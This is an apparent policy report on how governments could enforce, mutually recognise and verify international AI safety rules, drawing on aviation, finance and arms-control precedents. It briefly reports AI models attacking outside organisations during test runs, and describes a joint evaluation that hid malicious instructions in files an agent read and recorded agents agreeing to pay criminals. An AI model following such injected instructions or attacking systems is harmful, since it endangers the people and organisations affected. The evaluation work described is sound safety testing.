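The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

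The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules and what data they had used for training, and some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblower reports and appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

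The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about their models' attacks on outside organisations after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies. The attacks happened during test runs, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* notes, and the act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Companies must report serious incidents to the EU, but if the exclusion applies, the duty may not cover the stage at which the worst incidents of 2026 occurred. An accord could avoid this dispute by stating that its reporting duty also applies during research, testing and development.

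The act also lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. European law therefore already provides for the last of the seven steps, though nobody has yet negotiated such an agreement with China to cover the most dangerous models.

### Britain, Japan and China

Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money than CAISSI and tests leading models before release, but only with the companies' agreement. No law lets it demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Parliament would have to pass such a law even if the government ratified an accord, because treaties do not change British law by themselves.

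Japan's AI law of 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, which have a duty to cooperate but face no fine for refusing. Its AI safety institute publishes guidance and works with foreign counterparts. Like Britain, Japan could share much knowledge under an accord but could not force developers to contribute.

China has the most direct control over releases. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Officials can demand changes and suspend a service. But the assessments mainly cover politically forbidden content, discrimination and similar problems, so a model could pass and still be able to help someone build a weapon. The rules also exempt models that a company develops but does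 not offer to the Chinese public.

Chinese officials have begun to address the more extreme dangers. A national safety framework from September 2025 covers loss of human control, and the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded that year, links research institutes and represents the country abroad. Neither has legal authority over companies. Sharing reports abroad would also require the government's approval. Since 2021 China has forbidden companies to give information about undisclosed software flaws to foreigners other than the product's supplier, and a full account of how an AI agent broke into a computer would often reveal such a flaw.

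| Authority | Demand information | Test before release | Stop a release | Punish | Share abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal government | In limited cases | If the company agrees | Indirectly, by export control | Mainly for deception | Yes, if it chooses |
| California and New York | Yes | No | No | Yes, modest fines | Uncertain |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Can evaluate models, but gives no advance approval | Yes | Yes, large fines | Yes, under confidentiality agreements |
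| Britain | No | If the company agrees | No | No | Yes |
| Japan | Can ask | If the company agrees | No | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes, for public services | Yes | Yes | If the government approves |

### What could start now and what needs new law

Sharing test methods needs no new law anywhere. Governments could begin as soon as they trusted each other with the material, and an American president could promise it on their own authority. The other obligations depend more on where the developer is.

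| Obligation | United States | European Union | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notify incidents | State duties only; a national duty needs a law | In force, but disputed for models still in testing | In force for cybersecurity incidents; needs wider rules for AI |
| Test before release | Needs a law | Developers must test the most capable models | In force for public services; needs tests for dangerous abilities |
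| Secure model weights | Needs a law | In force for the most capable models | Needs specific rules |
| Ban named uses | Some crimes covered; most bans need a law | In force for listed uses | The government can issue rules |
| Limit or halt training | Needs a law | Needs a law | Needs new rules, which the government could impose quickly |

The EU offers an example of how a ban on a specific AI practice can work. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned the sale and use of AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent. National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, victims can go to court, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

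The United States is the main gap, although its companies build most of the models. One fairly short federal law could fill much of that gap by requiring incident reports from the start of testing, letting CAISSI inspect the records behind them, and allowing it to share the results with foreign authorities. The FRONTIER Act could include the reporting requirement, and Lau and colleagues describe a new cross-party House caucus of more than two dozen members that wants to write such bills. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Until Congress passes a law like this, an American president who signed an accord on incident reports could promise only to forward what the companies chose to tell him.

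## How national authorities could audit and recognise one another

If every country in an accord tested every new model itself, developers would have to pass dozens of similar tests, and most governments would need specialists they don't have. Mutual recognition avoids this because one authority tests a model and the others accept the result. But each country then depends on the quality of other countries' testing.

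### The weakest authority

Suppose five countries agree that a model cleared by any one of their authorities can be used in all five. Four of the authorities catch 90% of dangerous models, and the fifth catches 30%. Developers then submit ten dangerous models.

| How developers apply | Dangerous models released, on average |
| --- | --- |
| Two models go to each authority | 2.2 |
| All ten go to the lenient authority | 7 |
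| Each model goes to one authority after another until one clears it | 8 |

The first row looks tolerable only if developers spread themselves evenly across the authorities, and they would have little reason to do so. Even an honest company that believed its model was safe might choose the lenient authority because it was quicker and cheaper. So the weakest authority sets the standard for all five countries.

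The third row is worse still, because every new application is another chance for an authority to make a mistake. Five strict authorities, each catching 90%, would let through about four of the ten models if developers could apply to each in turn. This assumes that the authorities' mistakes are unrelated. If they all used the same tests, they would tend to miss the same models, and reapplying would help developers less. Each country therefore has to honour refusals made by the others.

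An accord could also require each developer to apply to the authority in the country where it is based. A lenient authority in a country without frontier developers would then do little damage, at least until a frontier developer moved there.

A mistaken approval can't be undone once a model's weights are public. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off when a second authority finds a danger that the first one missed, as Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026. Public weights also reach countries that never agreed to accept the lenient authority's verdict. It would make sense to require a second authority's approval before the weights of a very capable model are published. If a strict authority also had to approve, about 0.7 of the ten dangerous models would get through instead of seven, again assuming unrelated mistakes.

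### How aviation does it

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries must accept each other's certificates for aircraft and pilots if the issuing country meets the agreed minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets those standards. Since 1999 it has also audited governments to see whether they have the laws, inspectors and procedures to enforce the standards.

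ICAO reports that the average country had implemented 67.71% of what the auditors look for by the end of 2024. Scores were lowest for resolving known safety problems (57.14%), followed by continuing supervision and qualified staff (both about 63%). This suggests that governments find it easier to write rules than to apply them, and an AI audit limited to statutes would miss most of the problems.

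ICAO publishes each country's score and announces "significant safety concerns", nine of which remained unresolved in six countries at the end of 2024. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains that such a concern does not necessarily mean a country's airlines or aircraft are unsafe, since the problem may lie in the government's oversight.

ICAO cannot ground airlines, but its members can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign governments' oversight since 1992, and airlines from a country that fails may not add flights to the United States. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006, which sometimes includes every airline a country supervises. Thailand received a public warning from ICAO in June 2015, failed the American assessment that December, and regained its American rating in April 2025.

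Audits can also lead to reform. African Pilot (2026) reported that Nigeria's overall score rose from 70.23% to 91.45% after a follow-up visit in 2026. A 2023 audit had recorded 53 unsatisfactory answers on airports, and Nigeria's score in that area rose from 57.5% to a preliminary 95.16%.

The weak point is that auditors need the government's cooperation. ICAO postponed ten audits and other activities at states' request in the period covered by its 2024 figures, and it postponed an audit of the Philippines in 2025 for the same reason. It does consider past deferrals when choosing which states to audit next. An AI accord could go further by ending recognition automatically if a government delayed its audit by more than a few months.

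### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Other authorities relied on the American certificate and added limited checks of their own. But the FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The agency did not fully understand MCAS, software that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor.

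A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day, while the FAA was still telling other countries that it was airworthy. The European Union, Britain, Australia and Singapore followed China on 12 March, and the United States did so on 13 March.

The mistake came from one of the most respected authorities in the world, which other countries trusted because of its record. An audit would probably have rated it highly. Mutual recognition can therefore fail even when no member is weak, and a country needs to be free to stop trusting a particular product without first proving that the foreign authority is incompetent.

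Several authorities also changed how much they relied on the FAA. The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020, but the European regulator completed its own review before clearing it in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume commercial flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

A government could abuse the right to suspend recognition by shutting out a foreign competitor's model and calling it a safety measure. An accord could require the government to publish its reasons, as far as secrecy allowed, and to lift the suspension after a fixed time unless other authorities agreed with it.

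### Peer pressure against money laundering

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. Experts from other governments evaluate each member, grading its laws and how well it achieves 11 outcomes expected of a working system. The full membership then discusses their report.

The FATF may put a country with serious gaps on its grey list, which means the country has promised to fix them by agreed dates and accepts closer monitoring (FATF, 2026). The blacklist, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, is for the most serious cases.

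The grey list itself doesn't prohibit anything. American banks, for example, don't have to apply stricter checks to every customer connected with a listed country, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*. But many banks want to avoid the cost of checking risky customers, and investors may use the list as a quick guide to risk. So money can leave a listed country, or never arrive, without any government ordering it.

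In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Kida and Paetzold (2021) compared 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, using a statistical method that selects which other influences to control for. They estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was put on the grey list.

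That is a very large effect, and other researchers have found less. Kida and Paetzold cite earlier studies with small or inconsistent results. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) put the fall at 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. Their estimate may be lower partly because they tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done during the evaluation. After a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40–70% of the loss.

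Even the lower estimate would worry a finance minister, but it doesn't show that listing reduces crime. Lagarda and Verastegui say they measured financial pressure, not money laundering. A country could pass the laws needed to leave the list and then enforce them badly. An AI accord that copied the list would face the same risk, which is a reason to grade authorities on the dangerous models they catch as well as on their legal powers.

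The list also puts more pressure on some countries than on others. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade. The United States has never been on the grey list, although its 2016 evaluation found serious gaps in what officials could learn about companies' real owners. A public list of weak AI authorities would probably put much more pressure on a small state hoping to attract data centres than on the United States or China.

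Still, the United States and China both accept the evaluations. China was evaluated in 2019, and in October 2026 the FATF's members adopted a new report on the United States, due for publication in December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. The Trump administration rejects global regulation of AI, but it still lets foreign officials grade American law enforcement under this system. The evaluations are probably easier to accept because the experts examine government agencies but do not run them.

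### Banking standards without legal force

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, writes common standards for how much capital banks must hold. These standards have no legal force until each member puts them into its own rules.

Members of the Basel Committee have adopted its standards at very different speeds. In December 2017 the committee completed Basel III, its response to the 2008 financial crisis. It set January 2022 as the starting date for the last part, then postponed it to January 2023. Canada began in 2023 and Japan's largest banks in 2024. The EU applied most of the package in January 2025, while Britain chose January 2027. American regulators proposed a strict version in 2023, promised a milder one after banks objected, and still had no final rule at the start of 2026.

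The EU responded to the American delay by postponing its own rules on trading risks to 2027, partly so that its banks would not face stricter requirements than their American competitors. An AI standard without legal force would be open to the same argument, because European or Chinese companies could ask why they should wait for test results when American companies did not.

The Basel Committee also reviews its members' rules. In 2014 its reviewers graded the EU "materially non-compliant", a year after giving China the top grade. The EU suffered no penalty, but supervisors can at least use the reviews to see where a foreign bank's capital figures may be misleading.

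The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and consults about 70 others (FSB, 2026), but it cannot order any of them to act.

In August 2026 its current chair, Andrew Bailey, urged governments to support the safe release of frontier models because of the threat of cyberattacks. He warned that differences between countries' laws and defences "may themselves become a source of vulnerability" (quoted in Vasques, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). A bank in a strict country can fail because a supplier in a lenient one was hacked. This is the weakest-authority problem again, although it concerns resilience to attack more than model testing.

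### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues call their scheme for an International AI Organization jurisdictional certification. It involves four kinds of check.

| Who checks | Whom or what | Consequence of failing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National regulator | Frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres | No licence |
| Data centre operator | Customers who want computing power | No service for unlicensed companies or projects |
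| International AI Organization | Each country's laws and its ability to enforce them | No certificate |
| Certified countries | Trade with uncertified ones | No AI products in, no sensitive technology out |

Trager and colleagues suggested that licensing might begin with, for example, models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips. They proposed adjusting the compute limit over time. Developers would give their regulator details of a model's training and hardware in advance, and the regulator could check that the training had happened on the hardware described.

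A country that passed a licensing law but had no engineers to carry out inspections would fail the organisation's audit, which would cover enforcement as well as legislation. Its companies could then no longer sell AI products in certified countries, and neither could a foreign manufacturer whose supply chain relied on those companies' AI. The loss of trade would give the country's exporters a reason to demand a better regulator.

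Most treaties depend on members choosing to punish a cheat, which is burdensome, so each hopes that another will do it. Here the trade restrictions would be a condition of certification, so punishment would be automatic and governments would have to agree to stop it. But a country with a very large market could damage the whole system by leaving, because others might drop their restrictions to keep trading with it.

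The United States could threaten exactly that. If it failed an assessment, certified countries would have to stop buying AI products that many of their companies depend on, and few would do so. This kind of trade pressure works best when the target country depends on the trade more than its partners do. It might work on a tax haven for AI companies but not on the two countries that matter most.

Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft or a shipment of chips. Trager and colleagues acknowledge this and expect export controls to need further development. They also note that the great powers broadly shared an interest in safe aviation and in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas their interests in AI diverge. Some might use the organisation to learn rivals' secrets. That risk is lower if the organisation examines regulators rather than laboratories, but it may then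 lack evidence if a regulator covers for a company.

### The network of testing institutes

No organisation certifies AI authorities today. The nearest thing is the network of AI safety institutes that governments set up in November 2024. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

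The institutes have tested models together to find out why their results differ. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on mathematics, reading and general knowledge questions in several languages. They recorded settings such as the randomness and maximum length of answers so that they could discuss how these affected the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also used two software platforms for the tests, partly to make such tools work together better.

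Another exercise examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, with six other members, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third joint test, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covered AI agents in two parts, one on cybersecurity and one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The second part used 158 tasks in English and eight other languages. Some asked the agent to do something harmful, while others hid a malicious instruction in a file that the agent had to read for an innocent task. The tools were simulated, so no real money was sent when an agent agreed to pay a criminal. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people then checked those judgements.

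The main aim was to improve the testing method, not to rank models. The method matters for mutual recognition because two authorities could observe the same behaviour and report opposite conclusions to each other. For example, an agent failed if it refused a harmless task outright, even though refusing did no harm. Under this rule, a hypothetical agent that refused every task in a test with 50 harmful and 50 harmless tasks would score 50%, but it would score 100% in a country that counted every refusal as safe.

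The institutes have started to narrow such differences. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists principles the institutes agree on, including clear objectives, repeatable methods and estimates of uncertainty. It leaves open how flexible a common report template should be and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. By a 2026 meeting in Seoul, the institutes had completed their first best-practice guide, which is for outside evaluators.

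AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises an essay by the Canadian institute, which favours as much openness as possible but would withhold material about weapons, cyberattacks and ways around safeguards. Withholding this material is prudent, but it makes the results most important to an accord the hardest for foreign authorities to check.

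The United States is a member of the network and took part in the first joint test, but it is not listed among the participants in the exercises on languages and agents. The network produces common methods, which mutual recognition needs, but no member has yet promised to accept another's results.

### From joint tests to recognition

Medicines regulators have shown how audits can lead to recognition. The United States and the EU agreed to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but the American regulator first assessed the inspectorates of all 28 EU countries individually. It recognised eight in November 2017 and the last in July 2019. Because each inspectorate was assessed separately, strong ones could be recognised without waiting for the rest, and weak ones could not qualify on the EU's average performance.

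Medical laboratories already check their accuracy by testing samples from an organiser who knows what they contain. AI authorities could test one another in a similar way. One institute would train a set of small models, hide a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability in some of them, and ask the other institutes to identify which models have it.

This test could identify the weak authority in the earlier example with only ten prepared models. An authority that catches 90% of such models would find at least seven of the ten about 99 times in 100, while one that catches 30% would do so about once in 100. The planted abilities might be easier or harder to find than real ones, so the test would compare the authorities' skill rather than predict exactly how many dangerous models they would miss.

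Prepared models contain no company's secrets, so China could take part without joining the network or opening a laboratory. Chinese and American institutes would learn whether the other side's testers were competent, but not whether the other government was telling the truth about its best models.

Authorities could then begin by accepting each other's test reports while each making their own final decisions. For example, a European official could rely on a British finding about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks but still refuse to allow the model's release because European hospitals were poorly protected. Authorities whose judgements had matched for some time could later recognise each other's clearances in full.

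### Objections to mutual recognition

**Few countries can test frontier models.** Testing requires rare skills, a lot of computing power and access that developers may refuse. The best testers tend to live near the few companies that build such models. Poor countries have already had trouble meeting money-laundering standards designed by rich ones. In the least developed countries, evaluators gave low effectiveness ratings to 84% of the outcomes they assessed, according to The Tribune.

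Most countries need only enough experts to read a foreign report critically and the legal power to act on it, not a complete testing centre. Small countries could leave monitoring to the central organisation that Trager and colleagues propose, or share an institute, as some already share aviation inspectors. Too much sharing would repeat the problem of the 737 MAX, when many countries relied on one authority's mistake, so at least two institutes should test the most capable models separately.

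**Authorities may favour domestic companies.** Carmakers in the EU can sell a model in every member country once one national authority has approved it. Volkswagen obtained approval this way for diesel cars whose software reduced emissions during official tests. American researchers and regulators exposed the deception in 2015, although most of the cars were in Europe. A national authority may be reluctant to look for violations at an important domestic employer, and in AI it may also believe that strictness would help a rival state.

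The EU responded by letting the European Commission test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. An AI accord could similarly give foreign authorities the right to retest a sample of the models that the home authority had cleared. The home authority would then know that a retest might reveal its leniency. A state that refused all retesting could keep its secrets, but others would have good reason not to accept its certificates. Retesting should work fairly well among allies, but the United States and China would have to negotiate even over which models to sample.

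**Models change faster than authorities can audit them.** The FATF's current round of evaluations will take nearly six years. A frontier developer may replace its best model several times in that period, and Kerry and colleagues point out that models can gain abilities after release when others train them further. A certificate for last year's version may therefore be weak evidence about the one in use.

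Auditing the authority helps because its legal powers, staff and independence change more slowly than the models. But its tests can go out of date as quickly as the models do, so an authority that found last year's dangers could miss new ones. The prepared models would therefore have to change at least once a year, and recognition would expire for any authority that skipped the exercise. A clearance should cover one named version for perhaps six months, and end sooner if the developer retrains the model substantially or gives it powerful new tools. That would work for models on a company's servers, where the developer controls each change. For open-weight models, testers would have to try the likely modifications before release, because the weights cannot be recalled afterwards.

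## How rivals could check each other's compliance

Allies that doubt a clearance can test the model again. The United States and China would worry more about models that neither government had submitted for testing, because a secret programme could give its owner a decisive lead. Verification between them could miss minor breaches, but it would have to catch a serious one early enough for the other side to respond before the violator gained that lead. A 1989 American assessment of nuclear verification, which Gan cites, treated gathering information, judging how much a breach mattered and having countermeasures ready as separate tasks.

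### What nuclear inspectors count

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 must accept safeguards, which are checks that they are not using nuclear material for bombs. Each country keeps accounts of its material and reports them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors compare the reports with the plants' records, measure some of the material, and use seals and cameras to watch the rest. This resembles a networked accord, because a national authority does the bookkeeping and outsiders check it.

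The IAEA uses the term "significant quantity" for roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
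| The same materials in pure compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into weapon components. A yearly inspection might be enough for some low-enriched uranium but far too slow for plutonium metal. The estimates of conversion time are cautious because they assume the state has already built and tested every plant it needs.

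This system worked only for material that a state declared. Iraq had joined the treaty and passed its inspections, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq came very close to acquiring nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. After Iraq's defeat, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret programme. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a complex that IAEA inspectors had visited regularly.

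The most significant changes to safeguards came after 1991, according to Bytchkov and Carlson (2024). In 1993 the IAEA began looking for ways to check that a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. This work led to the Additional Protocol in 1997, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information, access to more places and the right to take environmental samples, such as dust from surfaces.

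Finding hidden nuclear activity is still much harder than checking what states declare. In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements and 137 of them also had additional protocols, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of the 182 states (41%). For 61 others with protocols, it could conclude this only about declared material.

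The United States and China are not among the 182. As recognised nuclear powers, they have voluntary agreements under which the IAEA chooses what to inspect from a list the state provides. Safeguards therefore offer an AI accord a good method but a poor precedent for inspecting the two countries that matter most.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Inspectors with full access would expose any cheating, so rivals would not need to trust each other. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse such access even when they intend to comply, because inspectors who can find forbidden weapons may also find secrets that would help an enemy in war.

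Suppose a rival must see 60 of a state's 100 military sites to deter cheating, but the state can show only 40 without exposing dangerous weaknesses. They cannot agree, although both might prefer fewer weapons. They could agree if a new sensor gave the rival the same confidence after visits to 30 sites.

Coe and Vaynman see the same problem in Iraq after 1991. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of presidential palaces and of the office that protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war. Coe and Vaynman cite recordings in which Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime, and they reject the common explanation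 that he wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons.

Britain had a less sinister reason to refuse inspectors in the early 1930s. Its stocks of war material were so low that an inspection would have shown France how little a British promise of help was worth. The great powers limited large warships between the wars because spies and reporters could easily spot a battleship under construction. They never agreed to limit aircraft, partly because civilian factories could switch to military production.

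The United States and the Soviet Union worked around this problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They settled for close monitoring of one production site, using a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

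### START and the Biological Weapons Convention

The START treaty of 1991 limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. Each side declared how many it had and where they were, and the other checked those declarations with its own satellites and inspectors. Inspections ran from 1994 to 2009, and the treaty also named three suspect sites in each country, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010).

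Each side could make 28 short-notice inspections a year, as the Union of Concerned Scientists notes. It could use fifteen of these to check updated declarations or suspect sites, with no more than two at any one facility, according to a treaty analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists. The limits spared the host constant visits, but the host could not know which sites the inspectors would choose.

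The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol* limited inspectors to confirming the number and type of declared items and the absence of others, using agreed size criteria. The host did not have to open a container too small to hold a missile. The American equipment list in *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* begins with measuring tapes, five of 30 metres and ten of 3 metres for each team. The host could also cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

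The successor treaty, New START, combined inspections with a database, notifications and satellites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016). Both countries made all 18 permitted inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. But inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. A verification system can balance openness and security well and still fail if either government stops wanting it.

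The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

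Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defences against biological attack.

Missiles are large and have no everyday civilian use, so a rival can learn most of what it needs to know by counting them. Biological weapons are harder to check, because a fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon and a small sample of a pathogen can grow into a large stock. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma facing states that want to limit the military uses of such technology without losing valuable civilian ones. AI falls between the two cases, because large data centres are about as easy to count as missiles but a trained model is easier to copy than any germ.

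### What outsiders can see of AI

New chips are the easiest part of AI to track. TSMC makes almost all the leading ones, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) therefore expect that authorities could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

Authorities would have more trouble with chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, whose researchers traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The sites it had catalogued held only 15% of the total. Epoch AI was looking for large sites and using public sources, so governments with intelligence agencies should be able to find many more. But Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no sales records and that states may refuse to open military data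 centres.

Large data centres also use a lot of power and need cooling equipment that is visible from space. Satellites can reliably find those that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 such chips, so satellite images would have to be combined with chip records, inspectors and informants.

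Three activities are much harder to see:

- **Research on algorithms** needs people and ideas more than large buildings. The estimates Barnett cites for how fast it cuts the compute needed for a given capability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.
- **Small or dispersed training** leaves fewer signs at each site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to become unworkable before the other parts of verification do, as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips.
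- **Use of an existing model** takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett gives the example of a model that needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, so a state could hardly prove that it had deleted every copy.

Researchers have proposed ways to check at least some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests reviewing training on monitored chips and using automatic filters to look for forbidden research in people's questions to models and the models' answers. This would cover only monitored chips and would involve reading a great deal of innocent private material. Barnett discusses regular interviews with researchers. He notes that few people can advance the frontier, so a government might find it hard to recruit the best of them secretly.

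### Which tools exist

| Stage | Tool | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In use | Satellite images, building permits and company records | Where large data centres are |
| In use | Checks on buyers of controlled chips | Whether the declared use fits the buyer's business |
| In use | Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | Projects that a state or company has not declared |
| Early trials | Software that reports a chip's approximate location | Whether the chip is still in the declared country |
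| Research | Recording a data centre's network traffic | Evidence of how it used its chips |
| Research | Rerunning parts of a declared training run | Whether the developer described the run honestly |
| Proposed | Audits of the capacity that cloud companies rent out | Who is using large amounts of compute |
| Proposed | Foreign inspectors and tamper-proof cameras in data centres | Whether forbidden training is taking place |

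Export officials could develop some of these tools before any accord exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates one check, comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business, as relatively established and not invasive. Auditing cloud capacity or asking a buyer to return randomly chosen chips at short notice would be new and relatively invasive. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was building optional software to help data-centre owners monitor their chips, including their location.

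Researchers on several projects are looking for an AI equivalent of the 1987 missile sensor, a way to show that a state has obeyed a limit without revealing its model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data entering and leaving a cluster, without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. The records would still need analysis to show whether the work was permitted, and the method covers only declared data centres.

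Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include satellites, but the proposals cover tracking new chips and finding hidden ones less thoroughly than watching declared facilities. The review covers only technical feasibility, not sovereignty, the issue over which many earlier inspection plans failed.

If governments did not trust the monitoring, they could switch off chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. This check would reveal little about the models, but the owners would lose the use of their chips.

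### An agreement with a clock

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) models a pause in which the time available for detection keeps shrinking. A leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while safety research continues. Either could secretly start again. The main variables are:

- **The response window, w:** the number of months before a secret advance becomes decisive.
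- **Monitoring, m:** the rate at which inspectors would detect a secret programme, in findings per month.
- **The cost of monitoring:** 27 × m for each state, in the same units as the payoffs.
- **The payoffs:** 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for an unanswered breakout and 1.0 for an open race.

Gan assumes that a finding of cheating is always correct and that the victim responds by racing, so a cheat gets 1.0 if caught in time and 3.2 if not. If c is the chance of being caught in time, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2c on average. This is no more than the 2.5 from restraint when c is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Since c = 1 − e^(−mw), m must be at least 0.383/w.

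The response window also depends on how much the states are willing to spend on monitoring. Restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither state will spend more than 1.5. That funds at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month, so the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

If the follower started a secret programme when the pause began, it would need 12 months to catch the leader. But compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a programme that started later would progress faster.

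| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Value of restraint after monitoring | Better than a race? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

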